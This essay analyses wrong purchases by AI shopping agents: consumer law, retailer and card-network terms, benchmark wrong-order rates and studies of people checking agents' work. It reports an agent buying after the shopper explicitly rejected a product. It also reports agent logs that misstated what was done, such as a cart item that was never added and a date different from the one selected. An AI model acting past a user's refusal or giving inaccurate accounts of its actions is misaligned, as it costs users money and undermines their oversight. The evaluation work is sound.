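Few merchants seem ready for mandates. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues looked for a Universal Commerce Protocol profile on the websites of merchants that two payment processors name as clients. They found one on 28 of the 429 sites they could check, or 6.5%, and 21 of the 28 belonged to shops on a single platform. This is only a rough guide, because a shop with a profile may not accept AP2 mandates, and a shop without one could use AP2 with another commerce system. At a shop that doesn't accept mandates, Ana can still tell her agent to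 stop before the final button and show her the checkout page, but she has to rely on the agent to stop.

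## The case for relying on returns and disputes

Ana could skip all these checks and rely on being able to undo a bad purchase. If lavender lotion arrives, she sends it back, and if the shop refuses, she disputes the charge with her card company. On this view, a confirmation is enough to proceed on, because she can fix most mistakes with a trip to the post office, without losing the full price.

People already rely on returns when they buy clothes online that may not fit. Some retailers apply the same approach in their terms for agents' purchases, though nobody seems to have argued for it at length. It works much better for the lotion than for the flight.

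### What a confirmation settles in law

An order email often confirms less than buyers assume. Under Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026), an acknowledgement means only that the retailer has received the order request, not that it has accepted the order or confirmed the price. Cartier's and Amazon's terms are similar.

This arrangement lets the seller cancel if it has mispriced something, but it can also help the buyer. Until the shop accepts, Ana has only made an offer, and in many countries she could legally withdraw it. Many shops also let customers cancel until the parcel leaves the warehouse.

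#### European rules

Article 11 of the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000, which member states apply through their own laws, requires a seller to acknowledge an online order without undue delay (EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database). The acknowledgement counts as received once the buyer is able to access it, so the email Ana never opened would count. Article 11 doesn't require the acknowledgement to list what she bought.

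The seller must also give the buyer a way to find and correct input errors before placing the order. Showing the cart before the final button would normally be enough, but when an agent does the shopping, only the agent sees that page. The shop could argue that it offered a chance to correct the scent and Ana's agent didn't take it. Ana could answer that the rule protects the person buying, and that she never got that chance. The shop's argument looks stronger, since it can't control who looks at its pages, but no court seems to have decided the point.

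The Consumer Rights Directive requires more. Under Article 8 (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2022), the seller must confirm the contract on a "durable medium", such as an email the buyer can keep. The confirmation must include the main characteristics of the goods and the total price, unless the seller has already supplied them in durable form. Scent is presumably a main characteristic of a lotion. But the seller has until delivery to send this information, so a vague email on the day of the order can be lawful if a fuller document follows by then.

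Neither directive settles whether the lavender order binds Ana, because the Consumer Rights Directive leaves the formation and validity of contracts mostly to national law. The order still might not bind her, because that directive requires the seller to ensure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges an obligation to pay, usually by labelling the order button clearly. If the seller fails to do so, the order doesn't bind the consumer.

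Ana never saw the button, so a literal reading of the rule might release her from every order her agent places, including the correct ones. A court would probably hesitate to go that far because she sent the agent to buy something, but this also seems to be untested.

New legislation may not resolve it soon. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act and changes to the Consumer Rights Directive. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, list protection in relation to AI agents among the questions that still need examining.

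#### American rules

The main US text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted. Its drafters expected software to make purchases. Under section 14, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. In their comments, the drafters treat such an agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. They also accept that courts might adapt the definition of "electronic agent" if software learned to act autonomously.

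An American buyer in Ana's position therefore couldn't get out of the lavender order merely because she never saw it. She might try section 10, which lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a seller's automated system. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* is one enacted version. To use it, the buyer must promptly tell the seller about the error, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. A seller's terms can't remove this right.

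The rule probably wouldn't help her, though. It applies only if the seller's system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, and a cart review page provides one. The error must also be the individual's own. It would count if she had clicked "Lavender" herself, but according to the drafters' comments, the rule doesn't cover errors by an electronic agent.

That leaves the ordinary law of mistake. When only one side was mistaken, it has a better chance of getting out of the contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake. A shop has no reason to suspect a mistake in an order for two bottles of lavender lotion, though it might suspect one in an order for 1,000.

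Also under Section 15 of the Act, an automated acknowledgement establishes that a system received a message but not, by itself, that the content received matches the content sent. But the section is about transmission between buyer and seller, and the lavender mistake happened before transmission.

### Target's terms for agents

Few people will go to court over a small purchase, so the shop's rules usually matter more. Target added a section on AI agents to its terms in March 2026, before launching an assistant that runs on Google's Gemini. The section covers only agents that both the customer and Target have approved, and Target prohibits other buying agents. A general web agent could therefore break the terms by shopping there.

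Target treats purchases by an approved agent as authorised by the customer, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will act exactly as the customer intends. Customers must review the agent's activity and promptly report anything unauthorised or outside the permissions they approved. *User Must Monitor Agent Activity* (2026), a record from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, shows that the review clause was still in Target's terms on 8 August.

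The customer pays for an agent's mistaken order but can usually return it. TechSpot reports that a Target spokesperson told Business Insider that products bought through Gemini remain eligible for returns and exchanges under the standard policy. For most of what Target sells, this makes the rule that customers pay for an agent's mistakes much less harsh.

Customers would find it harder to get a wrong variant treated as unauthorised. The permissions cover actions such as changing a cart or placing an order, subject to any limits the customer approves, so an agent that buys lavender lotion by mistake still had permission to place an order. Target says it will evaluate disputes by looking at the permissions in effect, account protections, evidence of authorisation and the applicable law. The customer's original instruction might count as evidence, but the terms don't mention it.

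### Disputing the charge

If a shop refuses a return, Ana can ask her card company for a chargeback, which reverses the payment. Mastercard tells developers that standard chargeback rights and dispute processes apply to agents' transactions. Visa also plans to keep essentially the same rules, based on the two questions about the consumer's intent and the merchant's handling that Forestell described to Ortutay and Sweet.

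Those questions work well when the seller is at fault. If the confirmation lists unscented lotion and the parcel contains lavender, the email is good evidence for Ana. But if the agent ordered lavender, the same kind of email helps the shop, which can show that the order and confirmation both list lavender and that it delivered lavender to the address on the order. Ana gave the agent her card, so nobody stole it, and the goods match their description. The shop can add that she had the email for days and didn't object. A signed mandate would strengthen its case.

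Ana's best evidence is the instruction she typed, which shows that the mistake happened before the order reached the seller. This gives her grounds to complain to the agent company, but it doesn't obviously give the card company grounds to take the money back from the seller.

Forestell said Visa was changing its payment tokens and the data it captures to prevent problems "in the middle", but he didn't tell Ortutay and Sweet who would pay when a problem occurred anyway. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* that the industry had no agreed answer in June 2026. Courtney Robinson of the finance company Akoya told a panel that companies were negotiating liability among themselves, with no standard for cases where an agent buys something the user didn't intend.

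Another panellist, the technology consultant Matt Maher, doubted that sellers could escape the problem through their terms. If an agent bought an unwanted blazer from Gap, he would still complain to Gap and expect a refund. A shop that wants to keep a regular customer may well give the refund, even if its terms allow it to refuse.

Banks may be less flexible. Aaron Painter, who runs the security company Nametag, told Kiplinger in November 2026 that banks hold customers responsible once they authorise an AI to act (*Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*). This is one executive's account, and banks' own rules may differ.

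The position in Britain is also unclear. Downes writes in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know* that nobody yet knows whether chargeback would cover purchases made within an AI platform. The same doubt applies to Section 75, a British protection for credit card purchases between £100 and £30,000. The UK competition regulator holds retailers responsible for the AI agents they use, even if another company designed them. That helps shoppers misled by a retailer's own assistant, but Ana's agent works for her rather than for the retailer.

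#### American Express's protection for agents' mistakes

American Express plans to cover the case that Visa's two questions leave open. According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, a registered agent would send the company the customer's authenticated purchase intent. If the purchase deviated from that intent, American Express would cover the full amount and other reasonable costs directly caused by the error.

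The customer would first have to start a return, where possible. The protection applies to US cards, and American Express may reject claims based on subjective requests, such as for the "best" product or a "really nice" one. Requirements such as "unscented" and "refundable" should be easier to verify, if the agent passes them on accurately.

This scheme depends on comparing the order with the request, so it helps to know what was in the cart. Merchants don't have to share that information. Gebb, an American Express executive, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that merchants could share it "to smooth out any disputes or chargebacks". A shop that delivered what the agent ordered would have good reason to share the cart, because the cart would show that the shop didn't make the mistake.

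In November, Kiplinger said American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases. American Express's own page still describes the protection as a future offering, so cardholders should check whether it has started before relying on it.

### Which errors can be undone

The Consumer Rights Directive gives Ana 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases of goods in the EU without giving a reason, so she doesn't need to prove that anyone made a mistake. She can withdraw even before the shop accepts her order. The refund includes the standard delivery charge, though she usually pays the return postage. Since 19 June 2026, online sellers have had to provide a prominent withdrawal function (K&L Gates, *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement*, 2026).

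The 14 days start when Ana, or someone she has named to receive the goods, gets them. For the lotion, that means the day her father takes the parcel. If he leaves it in a cupboard for three weeks, the period will normally end before anyone looks inside. (It can last up to 12 months longer if the seller never told Ana about the right.)

Her father should also read the label before he opens a bottle. The right doesn't cover sealed goods that are unsuitable for return for health or hygiene reasons once they have been opened, and a shop might argue that this includes lotion. It also excludes personalised goods and food that spoils quickly, so someone in Europe who received 72 unwanted eggs, as Matt Smith did, probably couldn't use it to return them.

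Travel gets much less protection. The withdrawal right doesn't apply to passenger transport, or to hotel stays, car rental and leisure services booked for a specific date. The directive doesn't cover healthcare, so a patient whose agent books the wrong appointment depends on the clinic's own rules.

US air travel has a separate rule with a much shorter deadline. The rule, published in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), applies to reservations made at least a week before departure. Airlines must let customers either hold a reservation at the quoted fare without paying, or cancel it without penalty, for at least 24 hours. The US Department of Transportation's *Guidance on the 24-hour reservation requirement* lets airlines choose which option to offer. If an airline offers only the free hold, an agent that pays immediately loses the rule's protection.

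The American rule doesn't cover Ana's flight from Lisbon to Oslo, so she would depend on the airline's policy, such as TAP's refund within 24 hours. Airlines also set their own rules for correcting names, and they will often fix a misspelling but refuse to transfer the ticket to another person. A ticket in Ana's name might therefore be useless to her father.

The table puts the six kinds of error roughly in order, starting with the easiest to undo:

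| Field | Usual remedy | Usual deadline | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant | Return the item | 14 days after delivery in the EU, or the shop's return period | Personalised goods or unsealed hygiene products |
| Quantity | Return the surplus or cancel the duplicate order | The same | Food that spoils, or a seller that won't take back part of an order |
| Recipient | Correct the address, or recover the parcel | Best done before dispatch | A stranger has the goods, and the seller can withhold the refund until they come back |
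| Price tier | Cancel the subscription or ticket | 14 days for many EU subscriptions, 24 hours for some flights | Non-refundable fares and fees |
| Date | Cancel and book again | 24 hours for some flights, otherwise the seller's policy | No EU withdrawal right for dated bookings |
| Passenger name | Ask the airline for a correction | The airline's policy | The ticket names a different person |

Which errors are easiest to reverse depends on what the agent bought. Two extra concert tickets, a quantity error, may be as hard to return as a flight on the wrong date. A shop can also have different rules for different products. Target accepts returns of most goods but doesn't refund the fee for its paid membership, Target Circle 360.

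### Noticing before the deadline

A return or refund helps only if Ana notices the error in time. Suppose *p* is the chance that she does, *c* is the cost of undoing the order, and *L* is what she loses if she misses the deadline. Then:

Expected loss from a wrong order = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *L*

Say the lotion cost 16 euros and return postage costs 5. Even if Ana never opens the email, her father may tell her about the lavender. If there is a 90% chance he tells her within 14 days, her expected loss is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 16, or 6.10 euros.

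Suppose the agent booked the 372-euro flight for 3 September instead of 9 March, and the airline gives a full refund within 24 hours and nothing afterwards. Only the confirmation is likely to reveal the error in that time. If Ana doesn't read it, *p* is zero and she loses all 372 euros.

If she reads half of her confirmations on the day they arrive, spots every error in those, and cancels without charge, both losses fall by half:

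| How often Ana reads confirmations the same day | Expected loss, wrong scent | Expected loss, wrong flight date |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.10 euros | 372 euros |
| Half the time | 3.05 euros | 186 euros |
| Always | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but the difference between the two purchases comes from when the deadlines start. The withdrawal period for the lotion starts on delivery, when someone can see the mistake. The refund period for the flight starts at booking and ends long before Ana goes to the airport.

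An unwanted subscription can cause the same trouble as the flight. If the agent turned the lotion order into a monthly delivery, the EU withdrawal period would run from the first parcel. The second parcel, which would reveal the mistake, might arrive two weeks after the period ended. Ana could probably still stop later deliveries, but she might have to pay for the second parcel.

The non-refundable fare is even harder to catch, because Ana would have to look up the fare code on the day of the booking. The mistake costs her nothing if she takes the trip, but if she has to cancel in February, the 24-hour window will have long passed.

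These losses occur only when an order is wrong. If one lotion order in 20 had the wrong scent, never reading the confirmation emails would cost Ana an average of about 30 cents per order, so she could reasonably ignore them. Ignoring flight confirmations would cost her an average of 18.60 euros per booking if one flight in 20 had the wrong date.

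## How often a completed purchase is the wrong one

The one-in-20 rate in that example was a guess, and Ana's best policy depends heavily on the real rate. She can leave most confirmation emails unread if one order in 500 is wrong, but she should open all of them if it is one in five. Nobody seems to have published a count of wrong orders among real purchases, so any estimate has to come from tests designed mostly to measure something else.

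### From a success rate to a wrong-order rate

Most tests report a success rate, which is the number of correct orders divided by the number of attempts. This doesn't show what share of confirmed orders are wrong, because the failed attempts include those in which the agent never bought anything.

If *C* is the share of attempts that end in a confirmed order, and *S* is the share that end in the right one, then:

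Wrong-order rate = (*C* − *S*) / *C*

Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of its attempts. If the other 40% all get stuck at a login page, *C* is also 60% and none of the confirmed orders are wrong. If 15 of every 40 failures are wrong purchases, *C* is 75% and the wrong-order rate is 20%, as in the earlier Bayes example. If every failure is a wrong purchase, the wrong-order rate is 40%. From the success rate alone, Ana can only work out that her wrong-order rate is between 0 and 40%.

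How often a completed purchase is the wrong one varies greatly between tests. In the *ClawBench* failures that Zhang and colleagues sampled, most agents never got as far as buying, and wrong variants made up only 4 of the 29 causes.

### A shop where nearly every run ends in a purchase

The wrong-order rate is easiest to calculate for *WebShop*, a simulated shop that Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) stocked with 1.18 million real products. The agent receives one of 12,087 written instructions, searches for a product, chooses options such as size or colour, and buys it. The shop's software scores the purchase out of 100 on its attributes, options and price, and a run succeeds only with full marks. Since runs normally end in a purchase, the wrong-order rate is roughly 100% minus the success rate.

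| Buyer | Average score | Success rate | Implied wrong-order rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule-based program | 45.6 | 9.6% | About 90% |
| Best trained agent | 62.4 | 28.7% | About 71% |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% | About 40% |

The agents in *WebShop* are far too old for Ana to learn anything from them about current ones. *WebShop* also scored four in ten purchases by expert shoppers as wrong. That rate is hard to believe, and some of those purchases would probably have satisfied a real customer. Yao and colleagues planned a second version that would score attributes and options more as a person would.

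A later experiment in the same shop shows how little the success rate can reveal about wrong purchases. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added their classifier to the agent with failing clicks, its success rate rose only from 8.5% to 13.5%, but the share of its purchases that were wrong fell from about 78% to about 41%. Both of these shares are artificially high because the researchers caused the failed clicks.

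*ShopSimulator* also scores whether the agent finishes with a product separately from whether the product is right. In nearly 80% of Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes at the buying step, it had bought without confirming the details or after the shopper had explicitly rejected the product. That percentage is a share of the mistakes, so it doesn't show how often the agent made them.

### When shoppers disclose only some of their needs

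In November, Visa (2026) published a test of 22 models from 12 AI companies. Each model attempted each of 15 shopping tasks three times, for a total of 990 runs. The tasks included buying a TV, a laptop and a personal care appliance. Another AI agent played the customer and held back some of its requirements.

In one task, the customer wants a TV and mentions a brand that a relative recommended and a membership with another supplier. The agent has to ask to find out the rest, including the budget, the games the TV must handle, and support for the HDR10+ picture format for family videos. To pass, it must uncover every requirement and then make the right decision, which can be to buy nothing.

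The models passed 57.2% of the runs. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, reports that versions of Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse tied for first with 82%, a Claude agent came third with 76%, and an OpenAI agent came sixth with 64%. The worst model passed 28.9%. Asking questions seems to have helped, since the five models that uncovered the most hidden requirements averaged 70.2%, and the five that uncovered the fewest averaged 44.4%.

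Visa also gives the figure that most tests omit, which is that 54% of the failed runs still ended in a purchase. Those runs are 23.1% of the total. If every successful run also ended in a purchase, then 80.3% of all runs did, and the share of purchases that failed the test was:

23.1 / 80.3 ≈ 29%

This figure is a minimum because some of the successful runs may have been correct decisions not to buy. Excluding them would reduce the total number of purchases and raise the percentage that were wrong. *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」* (蘇, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same test, gives slightly different figures (a 56.6% pass rate, with purchases in 53% of failures), but the minimum is still 29%.

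The figure is probably much lower for the best models, which failed 8 of their 45 runs. If about half of those failures were wrong purchases, as in the test overall, around one in ten of their completed purchases was wrong. This is a rough guess, because the announcement doesn't break down the failures by model.

A purchase can fail this test even if the product is suitable. To rule out lucky guesses, Visa fails an agent that never asks about family videos, even if the TV it buys plays them perfectly. The announcement doesn't include the number of such failures, so the share of unsuitable products could be below 29%.

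The results also varied between attempts. A model passed all three attempts at a task 34.2% of the time. If each attempt independently had a 57.2% chance of success, that figure would be about 19%, so some tasks must be consistently easier for some models. But 34.2% is still well below 57.2%, so an agent that chose the right laptop for Ana last month could easily choose the wrong one this month.

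The test ends when the agent decides what to buy. Visa plans to add checkout, payment and order placement, where agents can also enter the wrong address or leave a subscription box ticked. The 29% therefore covers only mistakes in choosing a product, made by agents whose customers deliberately gave them too little information.

### Full carts with something extra

An agent can also find everything the customer wants and then add something else. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) tested eight fairly small models that anyone can download. Each model served 100 simulated shoppers in a shop with 10,000 products. Every shopper had a list of products and quantities that the model could learn only through conversation.

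The strictest measure, exact-cart success, requires the cart to hold exactly what is on the list. A looser one also accepts carts that hold everything on the list plus extras. The difference between the two gives the share of full carts that contained something the shopper didn't want:

| Model | Exact cart | Full cart, extras allowed | Share of full carts with extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 54% | 59% | 8% |
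| Gemma 4 26B | 45% | 60% | 25% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 51% | 61% | 16% |
| Qwen3 30B | 30% | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 49% | 66% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 41% | 50% | 18% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 57% | 64% | 11% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 53% | 60% | 12% |

If shoppers paid only for full carts, the last column would be the wrong-order rate. If the agents had bought whatever was in the cart when the conversation ended, the rate could have been as high as 43% for the best model and 70% for the worst. The study has no checkout, so its results can't show which case is more realistic.

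Qwen3 30B had the lowest success rate but nearly the lowest share of carts with unwanted extras. It mostly failed by running out of time, which happened in 63% of its conversations. Qwen3.5 35B was the most likely to get everything on the list, but it also had the highest share of carts with extras, so its orders most needed checking. In one conversation, it added nine units of a product when the shopper wanted one, and the cart ended up with 28 different products instead of 15.

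These percentages are imprecise. Qwen3 30B's 9%, for instance, comes from 3 carts out of 33. The agents searched and filled the cart with ready-made functions, so they avoided the menus and forms of a real website. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde note that the simulated shopper sometimes made up for a poor search by giving the product's exact name. But the scoring doesn't accept substitutes, even ones a real customer might like just as well.

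### When the request identifies the product

Agents make fewer mistakes when they don't have to work out what the customer wants. Steiner and colleagues' November 2025 comparison of web interfaces includes 15 transactional tasks. In some, the agent gets a product's web address and has to add the product to the cart and check out. In others, it has to find a named product, such as a particular graphics card, and add all the offers for it to the cart. A task counts as complete if the shop's final state is correct.

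Using the shops' ordinary web pages, GPT-4.1 completed all 15 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 13, GPT-5 completed 10 and GPT-5 mini completed 8. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both completed 14 with each of three software interfaces that let them search and order without using the web pages.

Steiner and colleagues examined the errors of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that when transactional tasks failed through those interfaces, the agent had typically chosen the wrong variant. The failures rarely involved the cart or the checkout. Across all their tasks, the wrong choices tended to be similar to the correct product, such as a special edition instead of the standard version, or a kit of memory modules instead of a single module with the same capacity.

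If the one failure in 15 was a purchase of the wrong variant, the wrong-order rate for those agents was about 7%. The error analysis doesn't cover agents that used web pages, so GPT-5's failures there could have been wrong orders, missing orders or both. GPT-4.1 got all 15 orders right, but it would still do so about one time in 20 if 18% of its orders were normally wrong.

The type of shop probably matters as well. *RPTune* (2026) describes a system that searches seven merchants' catalogues for the product a customer has described. Overall, 8.1% of its wrong answers were the right product in the wrong variant, but at one merchant the share was 27.2%. The test involved no purchases, so it doesn't measure how often orders are wrong, but it suggests that a figure from an electronics shop could be a poor guide to lotion or shirts.

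### Tests that score dates and names

Travel tests check the details that are hardest to correct later, but their results are hard to convert into a rate of wrong orders. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) introduces BookingArena, which reports both how many individual conditions an agent met and how many tasks it got entirely right. OpenAI's Operator met the largest share of conditions of any agent tested, but it got few tasks entirely right. It often chose a date one day off, such as 14 May instead of 15 May.

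An agent can get most individual fields right and still place many wrong orders. Ana's flight has seven conditions. If an agent meets each one 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole booking right only 70% of the time (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). At 99% per condition, it gets the whole booking right 93% of the time. In practice, errors probably cluster, as Operator's did around dates, so more bookings would be entirely right for the same average score.

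A model judged each BookingArena run from only the final screenshot and web address. The scores therefore don't show how many incorrect runs would have ended in a confirmed booking.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) is stricter. In one task, the agent plans a trip from New York to San Francisco with four hotel nights and an economy car. It passes only if its actions, the values it enters, their order, the final records and its reply are all correct, and it has done nothing forbidden. A correct booking followed by an inaccurate reply would fail, so the failure rate would be higher than the rate of wrong orders.

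*AGIBenchmark* distinguishes duplicate tickets from missing ones in its task with the ambiguous booking reply. Counting those outcomes separately would make it possible to calculate a wrong-order rate.

The answer key is sometimes wrong. *EDGEGEN* (2026) gives an example from a set of automatically generated tests. Rachel Madsen asks an agent to book a flight for Elena Torres, but the key lists a ticket for Rachel Madsen on a different route. The request also names an airport that doesn't exist. An agent that correctly entered Elena Torres as the passenger would fail, and a test with many such keys would count orders as wrong that no customer would consider wrong.

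### What counts as the right order

The results of these tests differ partly because their designers define a correct purchase differently. The narrowest definition requires only that the stated fields match word for word. Others also include needs the customer never mentioned, or depend on whether a reasonable person would accept what arrived.

Agents do much worse when some requirements are unstated. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), agents can ask the customer up to ten questions before recommending a product. Seven models averaged 51.8% accuracy when the request had at most one unstated requirement, and 27.2% when it had three or more. Adding stated requirements had no such effect. Any product that meets all the criteria counts as correct, so the drop isn't simply the result of requiring one particular item.

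*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) includes some errands that require more than following explicit instructions. An agent may have to find a missing detail in the user's contacts or documents, or offer something that the request only implies, such as childcare for a night out. Most people would consider a booking at the right restaurant correct even if the agent didn't mention a babysitter, though the agent may not have been a very good assistant.

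A made-up set of 100 confirmed orders shows how the rate depends on the standard:

| Kind of order | Number | Stated fields, word for word | Unstated needs included | What Ana would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches everything | 70 | Right | Right | Right |
| Misses an unstated need that she can live with, such as a preferred departure time | 6 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Breaks an unstated need that matters, such as "no subscriptions" | 4 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
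| Differs only in wording, such as "fragrance-free" for "unscented" | 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Has a plain error, such as lavender | 15 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Wrong-order rate** | | **20%** | **30%** | **19%** |

The first and last standards give almost the same rate, but nine of the orders count as wrong under only one of them. Ana's checking procedure, which uses a list of acceptable values, would give a rate of 15% if the list covered only what she had asked for, or 19% if it also included her rule against subscriptions.

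A list of that kind seems the fairest basis for judging confirmations. It doesn't penalise an agent for buying fragrance-free lotion or for failing to guess what Ana never thought to mention. The stricter standard in the Visa test makes more sense for judging a shopping adviser, whose job includes finding out what the customer needs.

### A measurement on real orders

Existing tests support only a rough guess. When the request identifies the exact product, a capable agent may get a few percent of its orders wrong. When the agent has to choose products or work out unstated needs, it could get anywhere from about 10% to 30% wrong. These figures come from simulated shops, small samples and several older models, so the rate for current agents on ordinary errands could well be lower.

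To measure how often agents complete the wrong purchase, someone would have to take a random sample of real purchases by agents and compare each recorded order with the customer's original instruction. Reviewers would need to write down the acceptable values first, as in Ana's procedure, and could then ask the customer about doubtful cases. The sample should include orders that nobody complained about, and duplicate orders should count as errors.

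A study of 2,000 orders could be enough to estimate the overall rate of wrong purchases. If the true rate were 5%, the estimate would normally fall within about one percentage point of it. But a single average would hide differences between kinds of purchase, so the researchers would need enough orders to report flights, clothes and groceries separately. They should also separate orders that the customer approved before payment from those that the agent placed alone.

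Return rates are a poor proxy for how often an agent makes the wrong purchase. People return correct orders because, say, a shirt doesn't suit them, and they keep wrong ones because the mistake is small or they never notice it. Complaints and chargebacks would miss even more wrong purchases.

The main difficulty is getting the records, because the agent company has the instruction and the seller has the order. Amazon could match the two when its assistant buys from its own shop. For purchases elsewhere, the agent company could ask customers for permission to use their confirmations, though it would also need the order page when a confirmation leaves fields out. It should also save the pages the agent saw because, as de Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out, the agent's record is the only record of the terms displayed when it decided.

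There may not be many orders to sample yet. PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026) reported in September that people were using AI to decide what to buy before they were using it to pay. People who already let agents pay may choose simple purchases and watch them closely, so an early study could find a lower rate of wrong purchases than Ana would get if she typed a request and went back to work.

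## Whether a reader of the confirmation would notice the error

The earlier calculations mostly assumed that when Ana read a confirmation carefully, she caught every error that appeared in it, which was optimistic. Nobody seems to have tested how often people notice a wrong order by reading its confirmation, whether they or an agent placed the order.

People who use agents do miss errors. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of agent failures, covers 152 incidents, including 38 in which an agent could continue through several steps without the user seeing that something had gone wrong. The real share could be higher, because an error that nobody notices can't enter such a collection. To estimate how well Ana would do, we have to look at how well people check other things.

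### Printed ballots and drug labels

A printed ballot is probably the closest parallel to an order confirmation. In some American polling places, voters choose candidates on a touchscreen, then review a printed record before scanning it. Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues had 241 people vote on real machines they had modified to put an error on every printout. According to the University of Michigan's *Not enough voters detecting ballot errors and potential hacks, study finds* (2020), the voters missed over 93% of the errors. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the share who noticed rose from 7% to 16% when poll workers warned voters that the paper was the official record of their vote.

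Ana would probably do better than 7%. A ballot can list many contests that the voter barely cares about, while her lotion order has about six fields, all of which she wants to be right. But the voters had made their choices minutes earlier and were holding the paper, while Ana may see the email hours later, if she opens it at all. Trey Hood, who co-wrote a study of voters in Georgia, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that about half of them weren't checking their printed ballots.

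Hospital staff routinely check labels, and they also miss many errors. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving drugs to a patient, only 55% of participants identified a drug in the wrong strength or form, and 60% identified a mismatch between the name on the wristband and the one in the medical record. These errors roughly correspond to a wrong variant and a wrong passenger in a confirmation. The median participant completed only one of the seven items in the expected double-check.

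Hospitals often require two nurses to check high-risk drugs. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of this practice, distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones, in which one person more or less confirms what the other has said. Ana's check is primed if she reads the agent's message ("I've ordered two bottles of unscented lotion") just before opening the email. The evidence for even independent checks is limited. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates compared with a single check.

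Readbacks, in which someone repeats an instruction before carrying it out, resemble an agent restating a request before it shops, but the evidence on them is even more limited. *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery* surveyed 92 hospital staff, who mostly agreed that readbacks reduce communication errors, but it didn't count the errors that readbacks caught.

### People checking an agent's work

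*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which researchers watched people check a web agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, shows a written log of its steps beside screenshots of the browser.

In one task, participants had the agent add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart. One also asked for garlic puffs and fries. This participant believed the log, which listed three added items, but the cart in the browser held only two. It was the only wrong cart in nine attempts. In another task, the agent had to work out whether a family would save money with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a youth price that it couldn't find, and only three of those six participants noticed.

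In the second study, people judged finished answers with one of three kinds of summary. They identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different questions, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed them little besides that process.

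For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and compared it with the original one. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new interface. The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the improvement came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. Participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new interface, rating their confidence 4.8 out of 7 on average instead of 3.6. The new interface put a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent had logged it as met, even if the log was wrong.

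These participants knew their job was to judge the answers, and they had about five minutes for each. But they were checking researched facts, which is harder than checking the scent of a lotion. Even so, I hesitate to assume that Ana catches much more than half of the errors in a typical mix of orders.

Programmers who review an agent's code face a similar problem, because a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the available tests didn't reveal. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had one. In 79% of the tasks where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of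 5.

People were more careful after seeing the agent fail, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. These samples are small, but if shopping works the same way, receiving lavender lotion would make Ana read the next confirmation closely, and she might stop after a single correct order.

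In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), eight people each reviewed agents' work on five tasks. In the travel task, the agent's list of actions included "click July 4th" while the screenshot showed 9 July selected, so anyone who read only the list would have missed the wrong date. People also disagree about what counts as an error. In two hotel bookings, participants did not identify the agent's choice of a slightly more expensive hotel as an error, but that hotel had better transport, which some travellers would prefer. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. In a follow-up with 48 people, 81% preferred to check at points along the way, and checking this way cut the average time per task by 13.5%.

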